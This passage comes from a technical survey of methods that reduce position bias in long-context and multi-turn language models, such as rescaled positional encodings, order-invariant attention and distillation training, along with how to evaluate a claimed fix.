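| Tulu 2, real search queries | 56.9 → 57.2 | 35.3 → 43.1 | 46.6 → 61.5 |
| Vicuna, invented people | 53.7 → 57.8 | 43.6 → 51.2 | 60.2 → 68.8 |
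| Tulu 2, invented people | 80.4 → 82.2 | 60.3 → 75.2 | 95.8 → 96.1 |

Calibration raised accuracy in 11 of the 12 cases, but it didn't always shrink the bias. For Vicuna on invented people, the position gap grew from 16.6 to 17.6 points because accuracy rose most at the last position. Accuracy fell only for Vicuna on real queries with the answer first, by 5.5 points, so calibration can also make facts at the beginning harder for the model to use.

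Each additional document requires more passes through the model, so a conversation of 60 turns could need about 60 extra passes. The prompts also had the question both before and after the documents, unlike an ordinary chat. Hsieh and colleagues warn that the bias may sometimes be useful. In a dialogue, for instance, it could help a model prefer a correction to the earlier statement.

### Making distant text look closer

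Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, a different paper with the same main title, change the position numbers that rotary encoding uses. Dividing every position by 1.5 makes a token 8,300 tokens away look about 5,500 tokens away. They tried several divisors on Vicuna-7B with ten documents:

| Divisor | Answer at the beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56.0 | 51.0 | 68.0 |
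| 1 (original) | 64.0 | 57.4 | 64.8 |
| 1.5 | 65.2 | 60.0 | 64.0 |
| 2.5 | 59.5 | 57.5 | 57.0 |
| 1.2 to 1.8, depending on the head | 65.6 | 63.0 | 67.2 |

The last row is the paper's own method, Ms-PoE (multi-scale positional encoding), which gives each attention head its own divisor. It calculates the share of tokens that get at least three times the average attention from each head. Heads with a large share seem better at following relevant text when it moves, so they get divisors close to 1.2 and change least. Assigning the same divisors to heads at random gave an average accuracy of 61.7%, slightly below the original model's 62.1%, so it matters which heads get which divisors.

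The range of divisors matters too. A range of 1.2 to 1.8 gave an average of 65.3%, compared with 60.3% for 1 to 2 and 62.5% for 1.4 to 1.6. Zhang and colleagues chose 1.2 to 1.8 using the same task and model, so the result in the table may be inflated. On ZeroSCROLLS, a collection of other long-text tasks, the average scores of six models rose by 0.6 to 3.8 points.

*Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports much worse results for Ms-PoE on some other models. In a test of finding a code in a long list, Ms-PoE reduced Gemma-7B's accuracy from 82.3% to zero and Qwen1.5-7B's from 79.6% to 2.2%. Mistral-7B didn't produce normal replies until the researchers lowered the largest divisor to 1.2. Ms-PoE can therefore fail in obvious ways, producing broken text or wrong answers at every position.

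Zhang and colleagues describe Ms-PoE as adding no overhead, but in tests by Yu and colleagues it increased the running time for Llama-2-7B from 14 to 26 minutes on document questions and from 22 to 61 minutes on code lists. Yu and colleagues were comparing Ms-PoE with their own method, so a more careful implementation might run faster.

### Scaling one number per token

Yu and colleagues propose changing a single entry in each token's vector. They found that some entries rise or fall steadily from the beginning of the input to the end, so later layers can get a token's position from them. This pattern broke down when they stopped a stretch of tokens from attending to earlier ones, but hardly changed when they altered the position numbers, so the causal mask seems to be its main source.

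The search first finds entries that change steadily in more than a quarter of the layers and keeps the ten smoothest. It then scales each one separately and measures the effect on 100 artificial code-retrieval questions, which takes about ten minutes for a model with 7 billion parameters. The method then multiplies the best entry by a fixed factor, but only in the middle layers and when computing the last token's attention. In Mistral-7B, the best entry is number 213 and the factor is zero.

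The next table shows the best and worst results among eight models on lists of 140 code pairs, with accuracy in percent by the position of the requested pair:

| Model | Beginning | 25% | 50% | 75% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, original | 98.6 | 67.0 | 62.4 | 83.4 | 100 |
| Gemma-7B, scaled | 97.6 | 95.8 | 97.6 | 96.8 | 99.6 |
| Llama-2-13B, original | 74.2 | 39.0 | 70.4 | 84.4 | 86.8 |
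| Llama-2-13B, scaled | 41.2 | 17.0 | 49.6 | 76.8 | 84.8 |

Gemma's curve became almost flat, whereas Llama-2-13B lost 33 points at the beginning. The search used the same kind of task, so these results may not carry over to others. On document questions, the models' average accuracy improved by up to 9.3 points. Llama-2-7B gained the most, but its accuracy rose from 38.2% to 51.8% with the answer at the end and only from 32.4% to 33.6% with the answer at the beginning, so the difference between the two ends tripled.

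Running time rose slightly on document questions (from 14 minutes to 15) and more on code lists (from 22 to 32). To check that the models could still follow order, Yu and colleagues asked three of them to arrange events from long texts chronologically. Two scored the same as before and one scored a point higher. But all three scored below 30%, and their percentages appear to come from a test of only 96 questions, so this is weak evidence that a model with a scaled entry would still recognise turn 41 as a correction of turn 9.

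### Removing the effect of order

*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents PINE, a method that makes a model's output completely independent of the order of its documents. PINE lets all documents attend to one another, but within each document, tokens still attend only to earlier tokens. It also gives the documents new positions. For each document, it calculates, without position encoding, how strongly the others match it, and places the best matches nearest. It does the same for each token after the documents.

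Neither step uses the original order of the documents, so if a layer's input vectors don't depend on that order, its output vectors don't either. The first layer's input vectors represent only the tokens themselves, so this holds for every layer. Every order therefore gives the same output, and the position gap is zero.

A model can have no position gap and still be inaccurate. With Llama-3-70B and ten documents, PINE scored 1.2 points higher than ordinary inference did on average across positions, but with 20 documents it scored 2 points lower. PINE helped more when models judged which of two answers was better. On reasoning problems, Llama-3-70B's accuracy as a judge rose from 78.9% to 87.6%. Qwen1.5 models with 1.8 to 110 billion parameters also improved on these problems, though the 72-billion-parameter model gained less than a point. PINE roughly doubled the running time with two answers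 and multiplied it by eight with 20 documents.

PINE suits search results and competing answers because their order carries no information. In a dialogue, a later turn may correct an earlier one. If PINE treats each turn as a document, the model gives the same recommendation whether the homeowner corrected plasterboard to lime plaster or lime plaster to plasterboard, so it must be wrong in one of the two cases. On a test made of such pairs, no model could score above 50% with PINE.

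A developer could limit the damage by applying PINE only to parts of the input whose order doesn't matter, such as retrieved notes about separate subjects. They could also write a date or turn number into each message, so that the model could work out from the text which statement came later. Nobody appears to have tested how reliably models would do this. A developer can check by giving the model both versions of the correction, with the turn numbers in place. If it recommends the same paint for both, it has lost information that the reply depends on.

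## Training models to use the whole conversation

Developers can also train a model further so that it depends less on where information appears in the conversation. The methods tried so far teach different skills, such as finding evidence anywhere in the input, answering a request that arrives in pieces, or copying out old messages before answering. All of them raised test scores, but a model can score higher on conversations without becoming less biased by position. To check whether the bias fell, researchers need to test the model before and after training, moving only the evidence each time. Several studies, including the one on CPD, don't report such a test.

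### Evidence in every position

If the evidence can appear anywhere in the training examples, a model can't use position to guess which document matters. He, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Never Lost in the Middle*, trained a Chinese model with 13 billion parameters this way, using about 50,000 questions with supporting documents. They added distractors that a search engine had found for the question in 70% of the data, and random ones in the rest. They shuffled the documents in half of the examples and varied the maximum length evenly between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens. In 5% of the examples, no document contained the answer, and the correct reply was "I don't know."

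The model also learned a fixed reply format in which it repeated the question, listed the numbers of the relevant documents, and then answered. This put the question and the document numbers right before the answer.

He and colleagues varied the position of the evidence. Their model had to find the passage that matched a summary, and it was right about 99% of the time whether that passage came 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th or 20th. Most of the other open models did much worse from the tenth place on. However, a version trained only to handle longer inputs scored 7.5% on the original form of this task, so the first model's training taught it the task itself as well as how to perform evenly across positions.

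The next table shows what each part of the training added. The first score column gives word overlap with the correct answer, and the second gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | Questions about several documents | Finding the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Longer inputs only | 8.7 | 7.5 |
| Varied positions, answer only | 37.8 | 1.3 |
| Varied positions, document numbers, answer | 38.8 | 98.0 |
| Varied positions, question, document numbers, answer | 44.6 | 98.5 |

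Varied positions and harder distractors produced most of the gain on ordinary questions but none on finding the passage. The 1.3% on that task may partly reflect its format, since it asks for a passage number, and the missing step is where the model practises giving one.

### Learning from the model's own best position

A model that fails with the evidence in the middle often succeeds with the same evidence at the beginning. In *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) describe a question about the first orca in captivity. The model gave the correct answer, Wanda, when the relevant document was in any of the first four positions, but answered Moby Doll when it was in any of the other sixteen. The replies were identical up to the name. In a similar case, the model finished the answer correctly once the first token of the wrong name was corrected by hand.

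Their method, Pos2Distill, is a form of knowledge distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's probabilities. Here the teacher is a frozen copy of the student. It receives 20 documents with the relevant one first and writes a reply R. The student receives the same documents in several other orders, and both models then predict R token by token. For place *i*, the loss is

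L(i) = KL( p_teacher(R | evidence first) ‖ p_student(R | evidence in place i) )

Suppose the teacher gives the first tokens of "Wanda" and "Moby" probabilities of 80% and 20%, while the student gives them 30% and 70%. The divergence at this token is 0.53. It falls to 0.03 if the student moves to 70% and 30%. The two models already agree at most other tokens, so most of the loss comes from the tokens where position changed the answer.

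Some places are harder to correct than others, so the method gives each place a weight based on its average loss L̄(i):

wᵢ = exp(L̄(i)) / Σₖ exp(L̄(k))

If the evidence can appear in two places, with average losses of 0.2 and 0.8, the weights are 35% and 65%. A second factor gives more weight to the harder examples within each place. An anchoring term keeps training on the other places from damaging the model's performance when the evidence comes first. The total loss is the weighted sum of the losses plus this term.

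These are the accuracies of Qwen1.5-7B on real search queries with 20 documents, in percent:

| Training | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Average | Position gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6 | 57.3 | 56.9 | 57.3 | 60.9 | 61.2 | 16.7 |
| Imitating the teacher's text | 61.7 | 58.7 | 58.9 | 59.9 | 61.9 | 60.2 | 3.2 |
| Matching its probabilities | 61.7 | 64.3 | 65.6 | 66.4 | 67.6 | 65.1 | 5.9 |
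| With position weights | 64.5 | 66.5 | 67.8 | 67.3 | 67.4 | 66.7 | 3.3 |
| With weights and anchoring | 69.9 | 67.3 | 68.1 | 69.1 | 67.5 | 68.4 | 2.6 |

Imitating the teacher's text nearly closed the gap, but mainly by lowering accuracy at the best position by 12 points. The full method raised accuracy at every position except the first, where it fell by 3.7 points. The questions stayed the same while the evidence moved, so these results are direct evidence of a smaller position bias. The method needed only 300 training questions, each with the evidence in four places. It also worked on a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, where it cut the gap with 30 documents from 7.0 to 3.8 points.

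For questions that need two documents, the teacher receives both at the end of the input and writes out its reasoning. The student learns to reproduce that reasoning when the documents are elsewhere in the input. Over twelve arrangements, the gap for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 11.6 to 4.8 points. Wang and colleagues also tested LongFaith-SFT, another method that trains on written-out reasoning. It raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from about 14% to 44% but also increased its position bias, widening the gap from 4.4 to 5.9 points.

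None of these tests used dialogue. In the bathroom conversation, the teacher would see the plaster message wherever the model uses it best, perhaps just before the final question, and the student would see it in turn 9.

### An early method for conversational questions

When people ask a series of questions about a text, each answer is often close to the previous one. *Self-Supervised Position Debiasing for Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning teaches a model to favor answers near the previous one. On CANARD, a collection of such conversations, 80% of the gain from fine-tuning FlanT5-large, a small model from Google, came from questions whose answer was at most two places from the previous one.

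Their method, SOD, relies on the model being less biased before fine-tuning. The original model answers the training questions, a filter removes answers that differ too much from the human ones, and the remaining answers become a second training target:

L = (1 − α) L_human + α L_original

With α at 0.1 or 0.2, the human answers keep most of the weight. The table gives separate ROUGE-L scores for questions whose answer was in the usual place relative to the previous answer and for questions whose answer was elsewhere. CoQAR is a second dataset of the same kind.

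| Model | CANARD, usual place | CANARD, elsewhere | CoQAR, usual place | CoQAR, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.0 | 17.3 | 47.4 | 39.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 67.5 | 20.8 | 64.6 | 51.9 |
| SOD | 65.7 | 21.9 | 66.3 | 53.7 |

Liu and colleagues emphasise the gain of 1 to 2 points on the harder questions. But the difference between the two groups shrank only from 46.7 points with ordinary fine-tuning to 43.8 with their method on CANARD, and it hardly changed on CoQAR (12.7 and 12.6). They also didn't move any evidence. Because the groups contain different questions, some of the difference may be due to difficulty.

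### One model as teacher and student

*Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) uses a model's better performance on complete instructions to train it for sharded conversations. The training has two stages, both on primary-school maths problems split into pieces.

The first stage fine-tunes the model on conversations in which the assistant asks for missing facts or waits until it has every piece of the problem. The final reply is nearly always a correct solution that the model itself produced when given the whole problem in one message. GPT-4o split the problems into pieces, and GPT-4o mini wrote the interim replies.

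In the second stage, the student goes through a conversation such as the snowball problem, writing its own reply to each piece. The teacher is the original model with frozen weights. It receives all the pieces as a list in one message and writes a solution. Both then predict that solution token by token, the student from the conversation and the teacher from the list. The loss is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between their probabilities over the *n* tokens of the solution:

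L = (1/n) Σₜ JS(pₜ, qₜ)
JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), with m = (p + q)/2

Here *p* is the teacher's distribution and *q* the student's. Suppose the teacher assigns probabilities of 90% to "5" hours and 10% to "3" hours at the decisive token, while the student, which still doesn't account for the melting, assigns them 30% and 70%. The average *m* is 60% and 40%, and the divergence is about 0.21. The divergence can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, so a single badly wrong token can't dominate the loss. Training changes only a small set of added weights.

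The table shows accuracy in percent before and after both stages. The last column is the multi-turn score after both stages divided by the single-message score before them.

| Model | One message | Several turns | Share of original one-message score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.2 → 52.6 | 39.2 → 60.4 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5 → 72.3 | 44.7 → 71.7 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.0 → 82.6 | 58.9 → 78.7 | 93% |
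| OLMo-2-13B | 82.2 → 77.8 | 54.4 → 77.1 | 94% |
| Phi-4-14B | 89.4 → 88.0 | 61.2 → 82.4 | 92% |

Training closed between 75% and 100% of the original difference between the two conditions. Simply telling Llama-3.1-8B to wait for all the facts made it worse (31.3%). The first stage of training alone brought it to 55.6%. Adding the second stage brought it to 60.0% with prewritten earlier replies and 71.7% when the model wrote those replies itself. Practising with its own earlier replies therefore matters.

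Chen and colleagues checked for lost abilities mainly by giving the models the same maths problems in a single message. The 3-billion-parameter model lost 7.6 points, which makes its 100% less impressive. The others lost at most 4.4 points, with overlapping margins of error. The paper reports no tests of general knowledge or long documents. After brief extra training on 45 to 201 examples per task, the models also did much better at database queries and tool calls over several turns.

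In another check, the simulated user gave false values and corrected them later. Llama-3.1-8B scored 69.5%, compared with 71.0% on the same problems without corrections. The small drop is reassuring, but the test covered only 20 problems and could have missed a loss of several points.

The results show that a model can learn to handle a request that arrives in pieces, which mostly means not answering too soon. The conversations averaged about five turns and, after training, 1,000 to 1,300 tokens, so the results don't show that a model would recall lime plaster after fifty turns. The order of the pieces varied during training, but the results don't give accuracy by the position of each piece. Running the four versions of the snowball problem, with the melting fact in turns 2 to 5, before and after training would at least test the effect of position within a short chat.

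*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, for a similar goal. The model earns one reward for a correct reply and another for a reply to which the original model would assign a high probability if given the whole task in one message.

### Adding conversations to the training data

Open training recipes contain mostly single exchanges, so models may get too little training on multi-turn conversations. Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TURNWISE* with Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They made conversations of two to eight user turns by adding related requests or paraphrases, with generated replies, before existing requests.

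Their benchmark does much the same to test requests. A judge model compares the reply a model gives at the end of a conversation with its reply to the same request alone. A win rate of 50% means that the history made no difference on average. GPT-5.2 scored 47.6% and GPT-5 Chat 40.2%. The table shows Olmo's win rate and its scores on tests of instruction-following and knowledge:

| Training | Win rate | Instructions | Knowledge |
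|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.1 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| Fine-tuning on 10,000 conversations | 42.9 | 76.7 | 61.4 |
| Preference tuning without conversations | 35.0 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| Preference tuning with 10,000 conversations | 41.2 | 81.5 | 68.3 |

Fine-tuning on the conversations lowered scores on each of the other tests by about 5 points, while preference tuning lowered them little or not at all. In a second comparison, against another model's single-turn replies, Olmo's win rate fell as conversations got longer. Training on conversations raised the win rate at every turn and made it fall less steeply.

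Two details count against reading that flatter decline as a smaller position bias. First, in a related run, fine-tuning on conversations of up to eight turns raised the first win rate to 41.9%, while fine-tuning on the same data cut down to a single turn raised it to 40.2%, so most of the gain didn't require practice with earlier turns. Second, every test request makes sense without the history, so a model that ignored all earlier turns would score about 50%, better than GPT-5.2.

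### Copying out the relevant turn

A user can ask an assistant to quote relevant messages before it answers, and training can make this a habit. Pang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Consistency with Self-Recall Thinking*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to copy earlier turns word for word into its reasoning, between special markers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet first identified the smallest set of turns needed for each answer. The model learned from these examples and then from reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct formatting, one for similarity to the reference answer, and one for copying the right turns:

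reward = 2.5 × (turns in both sets / turns in either set) − 1.25

The two sets are the turns the model copied and the turns it needed. If the homeowner's question depends on turns 9 and 50, copying only those two earns 1.25. Copying only turn 9 earns 0, and copying turns 9 and 40 earns −0.42, so copying every turn doesn't help the model.

On a test built from dialogues of 8 to 32 turns, the model reached an F1 score of 78.4, compared with 75.0 for the best alternative. Without reinforcement learning, its recall of the needed turns fell from 92.5% to 85.3%. Pang and colleagues found that failing to copy a needed turn made up 23.5% of errors in 8-turn dialogues and 35.9% in 32-turn ones. These are shares of all errors, so they don't show how much more often the model failed to copy a needed turn in the longer dialogues.

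The study gives no accuracy by distance, and its data favour nearby evidence. To be selected, a dialogue needed at least one pair of a question and an earlier turn with

0.6 × similarity + 0.4 × e^(−0.15d) > 0.6

where *d* is the number of turns between them. One turn back, a similarity of 0.43 is enough. Ten turns back it takes 0.85, and twenty turns back 0.97. A remark about lime plaster 52 turns before a question about paint would have to be practically identical to the question. The researchers built the test with the same procedure, so a model with a strong recency bias could still do well on it.

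### How the training can go wrong

Training a model to overcome position bias can teach it a new shortcut. If the evidence were always in the middle, the model would probably learn to search the middle, as earlier experiments with fixed answer positions suggest. Even with varied positions, an inserted fact may stand out by its style or by a phrase such as "by the way". *Beyond Continuity* (2026), which studies abrupt changes of topic in conversations, proposes mixing examples with and without such phrases and holding out some of the phrases for testing.

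A model that picks turns from the right distribution of positions isn't necessarily using the whole conversation. In *CC-Mediation* (2026), models had to pick a turn in a conversation about a cultural conflict. The correct turn was about equally likely to be any from the third to the eighth, but Gemma-2-9B chose the third 76% of the time. After fine-tuning, its choices were spread almost exactly like the correct ones. This shows that the preference for early turns disappeared, but it doesn't show that the model used the conversation better, because picking turns at random would produce the same spread.

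Training can also remove a model's preference for recent corrections. Suppose a developer shuffles the messages in the training conversations but keeps the original answers. If a homeowner first writes that the walls are plasterboard and later corrects this to lime plaster, the correction comes first in half of the shuffled copies, while the target answer stays the same. The model learns to ignore order when deciding which statement is current. To avoid this, the developer should move only messages whose order doesn't matter, and include pairs of examples in which swapping two statements changes the correct answer.

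Finally, an improvement may not last beyond the trained length, though the evidence for documents is fairly encouraging. After training on inputs of 20 documents, Mistral-7B had a gap of 3.0 points with 50 documents, compared with 17.8 before training. But 50 documents are only about 8,000 tokens. By the dilution formula, a relevant token's attention score needs a lead about 2.5 points larger to keep the same share of attention at 100,000 tokens as at 8,000, and training on short inputs does not require a model to develop that larger lead.

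### Checking a claimed fix

The gaps that Li and colleagues measured in English for the larger models were so small that a new method could hardly improve on them in the same test. Gaps can be wider in other languages, so a check should cover more than one language.

Suppose a developer says new training has cured position bias because the average score on multi-turn conversations rose from 62 to 71. The invented figures below show what a tester could find with 500 facts in histories of 25,000 tokens, the longest used in training. Scores are percentages, and gaps are in percentage points.

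| Check | Before | After | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the fact in five places, from beginning to end | 84, 70, 62, 66, 88 | 85, 81, 79, 80, 87 | The gap fell from 26 to 8, and the ends stayed strong |
| Same places, after equal training with the fact always near the end | 84, 70, 62, 66, 88 | 80, 68, 63, 70, 91 | Extra training alone leaves a gap of 28 |
| Fact and question alone | 92 | 92 | Knowledge of the subject didn't change |
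| History without the fact | 15 | 16 | The model didn't learn to guess the answers |
| Gap with new wording and in another language | 27 | 11 | Little sign of a new shortcut |
| Correct answer for both orders of a correction | 81 | 64 | The model now confuses old and current facts |
| Gap at 100,000 tokens | 31 | 25 | Most of the improvement is lost at greater length |
| General single-message tests | 75 | 74 | No clear loss |

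The remaining gap of 8 points is probably real, since chance would produce a gap of about 2 points if one answer in ten changed between places. The drop on corrections is also too large to be due to chance, even with only 200 pairs.

The training reduced position bias, but only for facts that nobody corrects later, and mostly in conversations no longer than those in the training data. For a renovation chat, where people often change their minds, the old model could still be the better choice. The developer would have to add corrections and longer histories to the training data and then repeat all the checks, because the new data could again make the model less accurate on facts from the middle of the conversation.
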